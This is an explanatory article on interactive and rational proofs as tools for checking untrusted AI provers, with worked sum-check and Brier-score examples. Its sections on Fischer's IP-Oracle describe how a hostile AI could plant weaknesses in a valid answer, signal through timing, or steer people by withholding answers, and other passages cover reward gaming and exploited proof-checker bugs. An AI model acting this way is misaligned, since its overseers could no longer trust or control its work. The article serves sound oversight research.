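# Interactive proofs for verifying untrusted AI systems, and what they assume about the prover's reward

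## What is an interactive proof, and why does the prover's objective matter?

An interactive proof is a procedure that lets a weak, trusted party (the verifier) get a reliable answer from a powerful party it does not trust (the prover). The verifier has little computing time, but it can toss coins and ask questions. The prover answers the questions and may lie. After this exchange, the verifier accepts or rejects the prover's claim, and the procedure limits the probability that it accepts a false one.

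Computer scientists invented interactive proofs twice, independently, in 1985. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff wanted to measure how much a proof reveals beyond the truth of the claim. The journal version of their work, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, appeared in 1989. Babai, the other inventor, describes the prover in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* as the magician Merlin, "infinitely intelligent but never trusted", and the verifier as Arthur, an impatient king.

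### One exchange

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff give an example small enough to follow with numbers. It uses remainders on division by 15, keeping only those that share no factor with 15: 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11, 13 and 14. Squaring any of these gives a remainder of 1 or 4, so 1 and 4 are squares in this arithmetic and the other six are not.

The prover claims that 2 is not a square. To test this, the verifier picks one of the eight numbers at random, squares it (getting 1 or 4) and secretly tosses a coin. On heads it sends the square, and on tails it sends twice the square (2 or 8). The prover must say which way the coin fell.

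The verifier could look the answer up in a table for a number as small as 15. It needs help with a number hundreds of digits long whose factors it does not know, because Goldwasser and colleagues knew of no fast way to tell squares from non-squares in that case. It can still check the prover's answers, because it knows its own coin. If the claim is true, a prover able to recognise squares gets every coin right. Suppose instead that the prover falsely makes the same claim about 4. Multiplying 1 or 4 by 4 leaves 4 or 1, so the verifier's message is 1 or 4 with equal chance whichever way the coin fell. The prover can only guess, so its false claim passes twenty fresh coin flips with probability $2^{-20}$, less than one in a million.

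That figure is the same for a prover with a grudge against the verifier as for one that does not care, and more computing power does not improve it. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, the verifier need not know what program it is talking to; it has to trust only the randomness of its own coins. (Here the coins must also stay secret. In Babai's version Merlin sees them all, which would ruin this particular exchange, though Goldwasser and Sipser later showed that the two versions can prove exactly the same kinds of claim.)

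The general definition has two conditions. In the notation of Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, $S$ is the set of true claims and $x$ is the claim at issue:

- **Completeness:** if $x \in S$, the verifier accepts with probability at least $1-\epsilon_c$ when it talks to the honest prover $p$.
- **Soundness:** if $x \notin S$, the verifier rejects with probability at least $1-\epsilon_s$ when it talks to any prover $p'$ at all.

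The two error rates must add up to less than 1, and the verifier can shrink them by repeating the exchange and taking a majority vote. In the example with squares, $\epsilon_c$ is zero and $\epsilon_s$ is $2^{-20}$.

Soundness holds for every prover, but completeness holds only for a prover that follows the protocol. A prover that doesn't want to convince the verifier can answer at random or stop responding, and the verifier will then reject a true claim. A rejection therefore means that the claim was not proved, not that it is false. So the prover's objective matters a little even in the classical theory, because a prover can keep the verifier from confirming a true claim, although it cannot make the verifier accept a false one with probability above the stated error.

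### Why an AI system fits the prover's role

People who train AI systems increasingly ask for work that they cannot check by redoing it themselves. The field calls this problem scalable oversight. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes one version of it, in which a trusted verifier with bounded computing power must learn to solve tasks by interacting with a stronger, untrusted prover. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same roles, with a powerful model as the prover and a weaker model or a human as the verifier.

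Mathematics already has a case in which people checked an AI's proof without needing to know what the AI was trying to do. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof runs to roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small core program checks every logical step. That is too long for any human to read. A day later the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared the proof correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes precautions that would suit a hostile prover. The organisations used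 several independent checkers, two of which have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. They ran these checkers on an inert export of the code, out of reach of anything malicious in the original files.

Russell Impagliazzo, a complexity theorist, told the news agency AFP that AI may soon do most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain, "until next year, when AI progresses further" (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

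The classical theory applies less well when the verifier is a person. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that it models the verifier as an algorithm that performs every check exactly. Lean's core program comes close to this, but a tired person reading a long document does not, so a soundness bound derived for the algorithm does not automatically apply to that person.

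### A counting question and four classes of problem

The Lean proof was a single text, handed over once. Interaction becomes useful when no text of reasonable length would settle the matter, and counting questions are the standard case. Take the formula

$$x_1 \ \text{or}\ (x_2 \ \text{and}\ x_3)$$

where each of the three variables is either yes or no. There are eight settings. The formula is true in all four settings where $x_1$ is yes, and in one more, where $x_1$ is no and the other two are both yes. How many settings make it true? Five. Is that more than half? Yes, since half would be four.

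Anyone can do this sum by hand, so it is a convenient test case for protocols meant for much larger formulas. A formula with 100 variables has about $10^{30}$ settings. A verifier can quickly check any one setting, but it cannot check them all.

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by what it takes to solve or check them, and readers need to know four of these classes to follow the literature on proofs.

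**NP** contains the yes-or-no questions whose yes answers come with a short certificate that is quick to check. For example, if the question is "Does any setting of the variables make this formula true?", a certificate could be "set $x_1$ to yes." A no answer may have no such certificate. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates the difference with a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, which Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Anyone with the map data could add up its length, but researchers took another fourteen months to prove that no shorter trip existed, and the whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on one machine. It is still unknown whether every question with quickly checkable answers also has a quick method of finding them, which is the P versus NP problem.

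**#P** (read "sharp P") contains the counting versions of such questions, where the task is to find how many certificates there are. For the small formula the answer is 5. A list of five settings that work proves that there are at least five, but not that the other three fail. For a formula with 100 variables, the list could also be impractically long.

**PP** contains the questions of whether more than half of the possibilities work. A few such questions are enough to recover the exact count, even though answering them sounds much easier than counting. We can add a fourth variable as a switch, so that the new formula behaves like the original in one position and like a second formula, with a known number of true settings, in the other. If that known number is 4, the combined formula is true in 5 + 4 = 9 of 16 settings, which is more than half, so the original count must exceed 4. If the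 known number is 3, the total is 8 of 16, which is not more than half, so the original count is at most 5. Together, the two answers show that the count is 5.

**PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only moderately (as a fixed power of the input's length), however long it takes. This class includes counting, since a machine can step through the settings one at a time and keep only the current one and a running tally. It also includes questions about games. Suppose two players take turns setting a formula's variables, the first trying to make the formula true and the second trying to make it false. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is a PSPACE problem. In the small formula, the first player can do so by setting $x_1$ to yes. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a result of Feldman's that a prover with this much memory can convince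 the verifier of any true claim that an unlimited prover could.

It is now less certain how hard counting is. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT, a standard problem about logical formulas, takes time exponential in the number of variables. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), OpenAI's algorithm also counts the solutions. Fortnow had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis is false; Guan and colleagues describe the results as still under review. Even if the results hold up, the verifier's position barely changes, because the claimed running time still grows faster than any fixed power of the number of variables, and the verifier's running time is limited to a fixed power.

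### Stated reward, utility and learned objective

Soundness against every prover is a demanding standard. A verifier can often do far less work if it pays for answers under a rule that makes the true answer the most profitable. But this works only if the prover's objective is to maximize that payment. To discuss an AI system's objective, we need separate names for three things that are easily confused.

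In an example from Hammond and Adam-Day, a powerful AI system writes programs to match written specifications, in a way nobody can follow, and a weaker trusted system has to judge whether each program meets its specification. Suppose the developer trains the stronger system by giving it one point whenever a program passes a set of tests. That rule is the *stated reward*, meaning the reward that someone wrote down and that a computer can calculate from what happened.

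The *prover's utility* is whatever the system actually acts to maximise when it hands over a program. This might be points, or something the scoring rule doesn't measure, such as getting a particular piece of code into wide use.

The *learned objective* is the goal, if any, that training leaves in the system. Training on points for passed tests could produce a system that tries to meet the specification, one that tries to make tests pass by any available means, or one that tries to get the judge's approval. These systems earn the same points as long as the tests are good, but they can behave differently when some program passes the tests without meeting the specification.

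Theorists assign the prover a utility function in a mathematical model of the exchange, then derive what a prover with that function would do. A learned objective belongs to a particular trained network, and there may be no simple function that describes it. Applying a theorem about paid provers to an AI system therefore assumes that the learned objective supplies the utility, and that this utility matches the stated reward closely enough for the theorem to hold. Whether training produces such a match is an empirical question.

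Even if a system maximises its reward perfectly, the reward may not determine which solution it chooses. AISI notes that a reward signal may have several equally good solutions, and that a system could pick one that leaves an opening for later exploits. Since these solutions earn the same reward, anything else the system cares about can decide between them.

Hammond and Adam-Day model the exchange as a game in which each party tries to minimise a loss. They build in some conflict of interest by requiring that some change of play help a verifier without helping a prover. Their soundness condition still covers every prover, but the game's equilibria describe only provers that have the losses the game specifies.

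### Two ways of being unable to specify the payoff

When someone objects that a verifier "cannot specify the payoff", the complaint can mean either of two things, and they call for different remedies.

It can mean that the verifier does not know or control what the prover values. In the small formula example, the verifier can easily write a rule that gives one token for the answer 5 and nothing for any other number, but the rule cannot make the prover want tokens. A prover that gains more from having the verifier believe the answer is 4 will say 4 and forgo the token. Correctness is well defined here and the problem is the prover's utility, so a proof that is sound against every prover removes the problem.

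It can also mean that nobody can write a formula for a correct answer. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of an AI system that drafts a long legal contract. Every passage has to be right by human judgement. An expert can judge a given passage, but no one can write out the rule the expert applies. Chen and colleagues model such a judge as an oracle, which the verifier can query but not look inside. Each query takes an expert's time, so the verifier can make only a few. The difficulty remains even if the drafting system's only objective is to maximize its reward, since the verifier still has no formula for computing that reward. The classical proofs don't solve this problem either, because, as Chen and colleagues explain, they assume that the computation being checked has a complete mathematical description.

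A task can pose the difficulty about values, the difficulty about judgement, or both. The formula poses only the first when the prover has other interests, and the contract poses only the second when the drafter is cooperative. A contract drafted by a system whose objective nobody knows poses both.

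## What can be verified if nothing is assumed about the prover's goals?

Quite a lot, as long as somebody can write the question down exactly. Classical soundness is a limit on the most successful cheating strategy there is. The Boston University course notes *Lecture Notes 22* write the quantity at stake as a maximum over all provers $P^*$ that might talk to the verifier $V$:

$$\max_{P^*}\ \Pr[\,V \text{ accepts after talking to } P^*\,]$$

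When the claim is false, this maximum must be small. A prover's goals can affect the exchange only through the messages it sends, and the maximum covers every way of choosing them. The limit therefore applies to a hostile prover and to a neural network with no goal that anyone could describe.

The main tool for giving a verifier such a guarantee, even against strategies that nobody has thought of yet, is the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan designed in 1989. It is short enough to run by hand.

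### Sum-check on the small formula

The question is how many of the eight yes-or-no settings make "$x_1$ or ($x_2$ and $x_3$)" true, and the right answer is 5. If we write 1 for yes and 0 for no, the formula becomes a polynomial:

$$P(x_1,x_2,x_3) = x_1 + (1-x_1)\,x_2x_3$$

$P$ equals 1 on the five settings that work and 0 on the other three, so its values over the eight settings add up to 5. Because $P$ is a polynomial, it also has values at inputs such as $x_1 = 3$, which have no logical meaning, and the verifier uses these extra inputs to catch lies. All the arithmetic uses remainders on division by 101, so the only possible numbers are 0 to 100, and −17, for instance, is the same as 84.

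Goldreich's *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (2017) sets out the protocol with one round per variable. In the first round, the prover replaces $x_1$ with a variable $X$ and sums $P$ over the four settings of $x_2$ and $x_3$. In three of them, $x_2x_3$ is 0 and $P$ is $X$. In the fourth, $P$ is $X + (1-X) = 1$. The honest message is the sum, $1 + 3X$, which is a line. The verifier checks that the line's values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 4, add up to the claimed 5. It then picks one of the 101 numbers at random, and the prover must then justify the line's value at that number.

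A prover that claims the count is 4 cannot send $1 + 3X$, because those values add up to 5. It has to send a different line, say $1 + 2X$, with values 1 and 3. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at $X = 0$. Unless the verifier happens to pick 0, the prover now has a second false claim to defend. The exchange might continue like this:

| Round | True line | Liar's line | Verifier's random number | True value there | Liar's value there |
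|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 + 3X$ | $1 + 2X$ | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | $6 - 2X$ | $3 + X$ | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | $3 - 4X$ | $3 - X$ | 5 | 84 | 99 |

In the second round, the liar must send a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 7, the number it is now defending. In the third round, the new line's values at 0 and 1 must add up to 5. The verifier then puts 3, 2 and 5 into $P$ itself and gets $3 + (1-3)\cdot 2\cdot 5 = -17$, which is 84 modulo 101, so it rejects the liar's claim of 99.

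The lie goes undetected only if one of the random numbers falls where the prover's false line crosses the true one. The chance is at most 1/101 per round, so at most 3/101, or about 3%, over three rounds. Goldreich gives the general bound as $m \cdot d/|\mathbb{F}|$, where $m$ is the number of variables, $d$ is the highest power of any one variable and $|\mathbb{F}|$ is how many numbers the arithmetic uses. This bound holds "no matter what the prover does". If the protocol is run five times independently, the chance that the lie goes undetected every time is below one in 40 million.

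The prover must fix its line before it sees the random number. If the liar knew that the first number would be 3, it could send $61 + 84X$. This line's values at 0 and 1 add up to 105, which is 4 in this arithmetic, and its value at 3 is 10, the true value. The liar could then answer truthfully for the rest of the exchange, and the verifier would accept a count of 4. So the verifier's numbers must be unpredictable, but they don't have to stay secret afterwards, unlike the coins in the exchange about squares.

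With 100 variables, the verifier needs a range of more than $2^{100}$ numbers, since otherwise a false count that differed from the true one by a multiple of the range's size would look the same. A range this large also makes the chance of error tiny. The verifier still only has to do 100 rounds of simple checks and evaluate the polynomial once, but the honest prover has to add up about $2^{100}$ values for the first message alone.

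### From counting to all of PSPACE

In 1987 there were still good reasons to suspect that interactive proofs might not be much more powerful than written ones. *Lecture Notes 22* dates the result on counting to 13 December 1989, and thirteen days later Adi Shamir extended it to every problem in PSPACE. In the published version, Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, proved that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those that a machine can solve with a moderate amount of memory. (IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with a fast verifier.)

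Cook (2022), in *More Verifier Efficient Interactive Protocols for Bounded Space*, gives a version of the argument that avoids most of the logic. Suppose a machine has $S$ bits of memory, and the prover claims that it reaches the state "accept" after $T$ steps. Halfway through, the machine must be in one of its $2^S$ possible states. So the claim can be written as a sum over all possible middle states, where each term is the product of two factors. The first is 1 if the machine gets from the start to that state in $T/2$ steps, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if it gets from that state to "accept" in another $T/2$ steps, and 0 otherwise.

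Sum-check reduces this sum to a claim about one such product at a random point. Another technique then merges the product's two factors into a single claim about $T/2$ steps. Without this merging, the number of claims would double at each halving, eventually reaching $T$. Forty halvings are enough to reduce a trillion steps to a claim about a single step of the machine, which the verifier can check by itself.

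Each halving takes about $S$ rounds. For a machine with 1,000 bits of memory that runs for $2^{1000}$ steps, this comes to about a million rounds, which a computer can easily handle. But the prover's running time is exponential in the memory in Cook's protocol, and far longer in Shamir's original protocol. The verifier would still be protected against lies, but no AI system or other prover could produce the proof.

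### Proofs that a real machine can produce

In *Delegating Computation: Interactive Proofs for Muggles*, first presented in 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) asked for a protocol in which the honest prover's workload is also realistic, whereas earlier theory had allowed that prover unlimited computing power. The honest prover should run in time polynomial in the time the computation itself takes, and the verifier should need little more time than it takes to read the input. Proofs that meet both conditions are called doubly-efficient. Soundness must still hold against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power.

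In one of Goldreich's examples, the verifier has a list of who knows whom among $n$ people, and the prover claims that no four of them all know each other. There is no obvious short certificate that the claim is true, although four names would be enough to refute it if it were false. Checking it directly means going through every group of four, about $n^4$ in all. But a polynomial can count the groups of four who all know each other, so the prover can use sum-check to show that the count is zero. The prover's work stays within a fixed power of $n$, and the verifier does roughly as much work as reading the list.

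Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's own protocol covers a wider range of computations. It treats the computation as a layered circuit and uses sum-check to reduce a claim about the output to a claim about the layer below, and so on down to the input, which the verifier has. The number of rounds and the verifier's time grow with the number of layers, so the protocol works very well for computations that split into many parallel parts, and badly for a long chain of steps that each depend on the last. Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum later found a constant-round protocol that handles long chains too, but only if the computation uses little memory (less than the square root of the input's length). Goldreich lists as an open problem whether that limit can be raised to memory proportional to the input's length. He also shows that no computation needing substantially more memory than that can have a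 doubly-efficient proof.

Cryptographers can verify more by weakening soundness. In what they call an argument, false claims may have convincing proofs, but finding one must be infeasible. Given standard cryptographic assumptions, arguments exist for every problem a computer can solve in a reasonable time, and Chen and colleagues note that short arguments are already in wide practical use. Arguments still require no assumption about what the prover wants, but they do require a limit on what it can compute. That assumption is riskier for an AI system that might discover new algorithms than for the computers these schemes were designed for.

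### Silence, timing and choice

Fischer (2022), in *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, looked closely at what a hostile AI can still do if it can't get a false claim accepted, because his proposal depends on the answer. He wanted people to be able to use an untrusted AI for a "pivotal act", an action drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. In his design, which he calls an IP-Oracle, the AI runs in a sealed environment and exchanges messages only with a verifier program. Only the verifier's result leaves that environment.

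Fischer discards the messages because even a correct proof can reflect a choice made by the AI. Five settings make the small formula true, so an AI asked for a setting that works can pick any of the five. That choice hardly matters here, but a software specification may have an astronomical number of correct solutions, and a hostile AI could supply one with a weakness that the specification doesn't rule out.

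His remedy is to ask for the first valid answer in dictionary order, starting with the shortest. There is only one such answer, so the AI has nothing to choose. The verifier can find it with a series of yes-or-no questions. For the small formula, with 0 before 1, the questions would go like this:

- Is there a valid setting that starts with 0? Yes, and the AI can show one (011).
- Is there one that starts with 00? No. A failure to find one would prove nothing, so the AI has to use sum-check to show that the count of such settings is zero.
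- Is 010 valid? No, and the verifier can check this directly.

The answer is therefore 011, whatever the AI would have preferred. With 100 variables, the same procedure takes about 100 questions. Cook's protocol has a related property, which he calls unambiguous: a prover that departs from the prescribed messages will almost certainly fail, even when its claim is true. An AI that wants its proof accepted therefore has almost no room to hide anything in the proof itself.

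Proving that an answer comes first can be far harder than finding some answer, though, because the AI has to show that every earlier candidate fails. The 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is an extreme case, since nobody could hope to rule out every shorter text. Fischer did not know how much extra work the AI would have to do under the protocol, and thought the extra work might make the whole approach useless.

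The AI can also choose when to reply, and a delay can carry information. Fischer's fix is for the verifier to set a deadline, treat a late reply as no reply, and release nothing before the deadline.

An AI that withholds answers is harder to deal with. Suppose people ask for three different designs, and the AI could supply any of them with a proof but answers only the third request. The proof is sound and the design meets its specification, but the AI has decided which design they build. Over ten such requests, it could produce any of 1,024 patterns of answers and silences. Fischer called this strategic non-cooperation and considered it "a potentially fatal obstacle".

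Fischer suggested two partial defences. People could run several AIs on problems of varying difficulty and stop using any that seems to hold back, but they would have to know how hard each problem is. Or they could decide in advance which question follows each possible result. The AI could then no longer lead them to questions outside the plan, though it could still choose among the planned ones through its answers, and he feared that people might not be able to think of a good enough plan on their own. Rewarding the AI for answers might discourage it from staying silent, but the guarantee would then depend again on what the AI wants.

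### Wrong statements and faulty checkers

Fischer thought the main obstacle to his oracle's usefulness was that nobody has a mathematical definition of the questions people most want answered. Carlson (2021), in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, had already proposed using interactive proofs to show that an AI is safe and its values are aligned. Someone would first have to turn "safe" into a statement that a verifier can test, and the proof would establish safety only to the extent that the statement captured it.

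Even a small mistake in the formal statement can lead the protocol to verify the wrong answer. Suppose the person who asked about the small formula meant "or" as "one or the other but not both". The setting where all three variables are yes then no longer counts, and the right answer is 4. An honest prover would still prove that the count is 5, because that is true of the polynomial someone wrote down, and every check would pass. More rounds or a larger range of numbers would not help. Someone has to compare the formal statement with what people wanted, outside the protocol.

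The checker can also be wrong, since real verifiers are programs with bugs. In July 2026 the developers of the proof checker Lean fixed two bugs within a week that could make its core program accept any statement, including false ones. According to Lean's release note of 22 July 2026, Patrick Hulin found the earlier bug with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Only malicious code running in the same process as the core program could exploit it, and such code already had more direct ways to cheat. The method Lean recommends for checking proofs from dishonest sources was safe.

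That route was not safe from the other bug, as Lean's release note of 28 July 2026 acknowledges. Ramana Kumar had used that bug to publish a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whether a simple rule for halving and tripling whole numbers always leads to 1. He produced it with AI assistance, according to the developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that Nanoda, an independent checker, had also accepted the false proof, and that other proof assistants have had soundness bugs. Nanoda did not have Lean's bug, but Kumar's proof also exploited an unrelated one in Nanoda.

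Bugs like these rarely matter when the prover is honest, because ordinary mistakes are unlikely to trigger them. A hostile prover would search for them, and AI systems are getting good at this. Adding a second checker may not stop such a prover, since Kumar showed that a single text can defeat two. A later release of Lean fixed further bugs in the core program, including one that let through a bogus proof that Nanoda also accepted. The developers believe that another checker, Lean4Lean, does not have that bug. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) describes a formal proof that parts of the checker are correct, and work on this proof had already exposed a soundness bug. The sum-check verifier gives a prover much less to exploit, since it does little more than add pairs of numbers and evaluate one polynomial, but someone still has to program it correctly and give it random numbers that the prover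 cannot predict.

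## How does a rational Merlin-Arthur protocol get a correct answer without checking it?

With sum-check, a verifier needs 100 rounds to confirm how many settings make a 100-variable formula true. If the prover cares only about money, a single message containing the count is enough. The verifier tests the formula on one random setting and uses the result to calculate a payment. On average, the payment is highest when the prover reports the true count.

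*Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) introduced this kind of exchange, presenting it as a sequel to the story of Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, tired of poverty, refuses to prove any more theorems for free, so Arthur pays him a dollar for each proof that passes the usual checks. Arthur then realises that if Merlin works for money, a well-chosen payment can replace most of the checking.

### The definition

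Let $x$ be the question, $f(x)$ the right answer and $y$ the answer that the prover gives. A one-round rational Merlin-Arthur protocol for $f$ is a payment rule $R(x,y)$, which may involve coin tosses and never yields a negative amount, with two properties:

- The verifier can compute $R(x,y)$ in time polynomial in the lengths of $x$ and $y$.
- $\mathbb{E}[R(x,f(x))] > \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$ for every $y \neq f(x)$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the verifier's coin tosses.

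$R$ is the stated reward. The *reward gap*, which some papers call the utility gap, is the least that a prover loses on average by giving a wrong answer.

The verifier believes whatever answer it receives, without checking it or deciding whether to accept it. It reasons that the prover can work out $f(x)$, that the prover maximises its average payment, and that only $f(x)$ achieves the maximum. In the small formula from earlier, "$x_1$ or ($x_2$ and $x_3$)", a random setting that works rules out a count of 0, but it is almost as likely under a count of 4 as under the true count of 5. A prover that says 4 will earn less on average, but the verifier will not catch it.

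Azar and Micali point out that the prover need not care about money. Any process whose output maximises the average of $R$ would work.

### Turning a count into a forecast

Azar and Micali borrowed their payment rule from the study of forecasting. One day's weather cannot show whether a forecast of a 70% chance of rain was right, but a payment rule can let forecasters earn the most, on average, by reporting the probability they believe. A rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. G. W. Brier published a popular one in a meteorology journal in 1950.

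A count can serve as a forecast. If five of the eight settings make the formula true, a random setting makes it true with probability 5/8, so a prover that reports 5 is in effect forecasting a 62.5% chance. The verifier doesn't have to wait for any weather, because it can try a random setting itself. For a formula with $n$ variables, the protocol has three steps:

1. The prover reports a count $y$, and the verifier turns it into a share, $q = y/2^n$.
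2. The verifier picks one of the $2^n$ settings at random and evaluates the formula. It writes $b = 1$ if the formula is true and $b = 0$ if it is false.
3. The verifier pays the prover $2 - 2(b-q)^2$.

The payment is 2 if the prover was certain and right, and 0 if it was certain and wrong.

Brier's rule usually appears in a longer form. It takes twice the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, then subtracts the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities, then subtracts 1. The result lies between −2 and 0, so Azar and Micali add 2 to keep the payment from being negative. When $b = 1$ this gives

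$$2q - \left[q^2 + (1-q)^2\right] + 1 \;=\; 4q - 2q^2 \;=\; 2 - 2(1-q)^2,$$

and when $b = 0$ the same steps give $2 - 2q^2$. Both are cases of $2 - 2(b-q)^2$.

Now let $p$ be the true share of settings that work. The random setting gives $b = 1$ with probability $p$, so the average payment is

$$p\left[2 - 2(1-q)^2\right] + (1-p)\left[2 - 2q^2\right] \;=\; 2 - 2p(1-p) - 2(p-q)^2.$$

The prover cannot change the first two terms, since $p$ depends only on the formula. The last term is the penalty for a wrong report, which is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise.

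For the small formula, $p = 5/8$, and the payments come out as follows:

| Count reported | Payment if the setting works | Payment if it fails | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.71875 | 1.21875 | 1.53125 |
| 6 | 1.875 | 0.875 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 1.25 |

A prover that gives the true answer earns 1.53125 on average, and one that gives either of the nearest wrong answers, 4 or 6, earns 1.5. The reward gap is therefore 1/32. But if the random setting fails, an honest prover gets only 1.21875, while a prover that says 4 always gets 1.5.

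The squares in the rule are essential. Suppose the verifier instead paid the forecast probability of the actual outcome, which is $q$ if the setting works and $1-q$ if it fails. The average payment would then be 34/64 for reporting 5 and 40/64 for reporting 8. Because more than half of the settings work, the prover would earn the most by claiming that all of them do.

A small error in the payment rule can remove the incentive. Azar and Micali's numbered steps give the rule correctly, but an equation later in the same proof omits the factor of 2 in front of the forecast probability. Under the misprinted rule, a prover would earn exactly 1 on average whether it reported 5 or 4. In larger formulas, its best report would lie halfway between the true share and one half. A verifier that used the misprinted rule would get wrong answers from a prover that maximised its payment, and nothing in the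 exchange would reveal the mistake.

### What one message can settle

Every problem in #P translates into counting the variable assignments that make some formula true, so the protocol covers the whole class in one round. The verifier's work grows linearly with the length of the formula. The honest prover only has to find the count, though that may be very hard, and it reveals nothing except the answer.

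The same message is enough to decide every problem in PP. To learn whether more than half of the $2^n$ settings work, the verifier asks for the number that work, pays the prover for the answer by Brier's rule, and compares that number with $2^{n-1}$.

One round is also enough for the *polynomial hierarchy*, which contains questions of the form "Is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move such that...", with a fixed number of alternations. One example is whether the first player in a game can force a win within ten moves, provided the winner can be checked quickly. Toda's theorem shows how to answer any such question with a single query about a count, and the verifier can pay the prover for that count.

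In a classical Merlin-Arthur proof, the prover also sends one message, but the verifier must test it well enough to reject a false claim from any prover, which limits what the verifier can learn. Many complexity theorists expect these proofs to cover exactly the problems in NP, the ones with short certificates. They also doubt that such proofs could show that a formula is false under every setting of its variables, because the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to a fixed number of alternations. In a rational protocol, the verifier asks how many settings make the formula true, and the prover answers 0 if there are none.

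A rational Merlin-Arthur proof depends on the verifier's coin tosses, which hardly seem to help in a classical one. Without coins, the verifier can reward only what it can work out exactly from the answer. It could reward the prover for a short round trip through Sweden, as in the earlier example, but not for an accurate count, because it has no exact figure to compare the count with. Azar and Micali show that payment rules without coins cover only optimisation problems like the round trip.

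### Lying now to earn more later

A verifier with several questions for the same prover faces a new problem. As Azar and Micali put it in slides for a talk on their work, "Merlin may lie today to get better reward tomorrow".

Brier's rule makes this possible because an honest prover earns different amounts on different questions. An honest report on a formula with true share $p$ earns $2 - 2p(1-p)$ on average, which is 2 for a formula that is never true and 1.5 for one that is true half the time. A prover therefore gains if it can steer the verifier towards formulas whose true share is close to 0 or 1.

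Suppose the verifier first asks about the small formula. If the answer is more than 4, it next asks about a formula that is true in four of eight settings. Otherwise, it asks about a formula that is never true. A prover that answers both questions honestly earns 1.53125 + 1.5 = 3.03125 on average. A prover that says 4 to the first question and then tells the truth earns 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 on average, because the lie lowers its expected reward on the first question by only 1/32 and raises its reward on the second by 1/2.

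Azar and Micali's solution is to make later payments so small that they can never make up for an earlier lie. They first rescale the payments to lie between 0 and 1, which for the small formula means halving them. The reward gap, written $\Delta$, is then 1/64. They multiply the payment for the second question by a discount $\gamma$, the payment for the third by $\gamma^2$, and so on, with

$$\gamma = \frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta} = \frac{1/64}{65/64} = \frac{1}{65}.$$

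The second question therefore has a weight of 1/65 and the third 1/4225. The weights of all the questions after the first add up to less than $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 1/64$, however many there are. No payment exceeds 1 before weighting, so a prover that lies on the first question gains less than 1/64 from later questions, but it loses at least 1/64 on the first. The same reasoning applies to every later question, with the amounts scaled down.

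With these weights, the honest prover in the two-question example again earns more than the prover that lies first, about 0.777 compared with about 0.765. But the incentives to answer later questions correctly are now weak. A wrong answer to the third question can reduce the prover's reward by as little as 1/64 of 1/4225, or about four millionths, of the maximum payment for a single answer.

### Counts of counts

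The verifier needs to ask several questions when testing one possibility is itself a counting problem. For example, suppose it wants to know for how many of the two values of $x_1$ the formula is true in more than half of the four settings of $x_2$ and $x_3$. The answer is 1, because the formula is true in all four settings when $x_1$ is yes but in only one when $x_1$ is no.

Azar (2014), in *Super-Efficient Rational Proofs*, his doctoral thesis, describes an order of play that suits such nested questions. Applied to this case, it runs like this:

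1. The prover answers the outer question, here with 1 out of 2.
2. The verifier picks a value of $x_1$ at random, say no, and asks how many of the four remaining settings work.
3. The prover answers 1. The verifier tries a random setting of $x_2$ and $x_3$ and pays for this inner answer by Brier's rule.
4. Since 1 is not more than half of 4, the verifier writes $b = 0$ and uses this $b$ to pay for the outer answer.

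The weak point is that the prover itself supplies the evidence for its outer answer. If the two payments had equal weight, the prover could claim that both values of $x_1$ pass and support this with a false inner count of 3 whenever the verifier picked no. It would earn 3.5625 on average by lying this way, compared with 3.3125 by being honest. Azar fixes this by shrinking the payment for the outer answer. With a weight of one tenth, the prover earns 1.7625 on average by lying and 1.9625 by being honest.

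The order of the questions also matters, because a prover that already knew the value of $b$ would forecast it with certainty and collect the full payment. The proof sketch in Azar and Micali's 2012 paper puts the outer question last. This is safe if the verifier asks a separate prover that has not seen the test, but a single prover that has just answered the inner question could work out $b$. In the thesis, the prover answers the outer question first, which prevents this.

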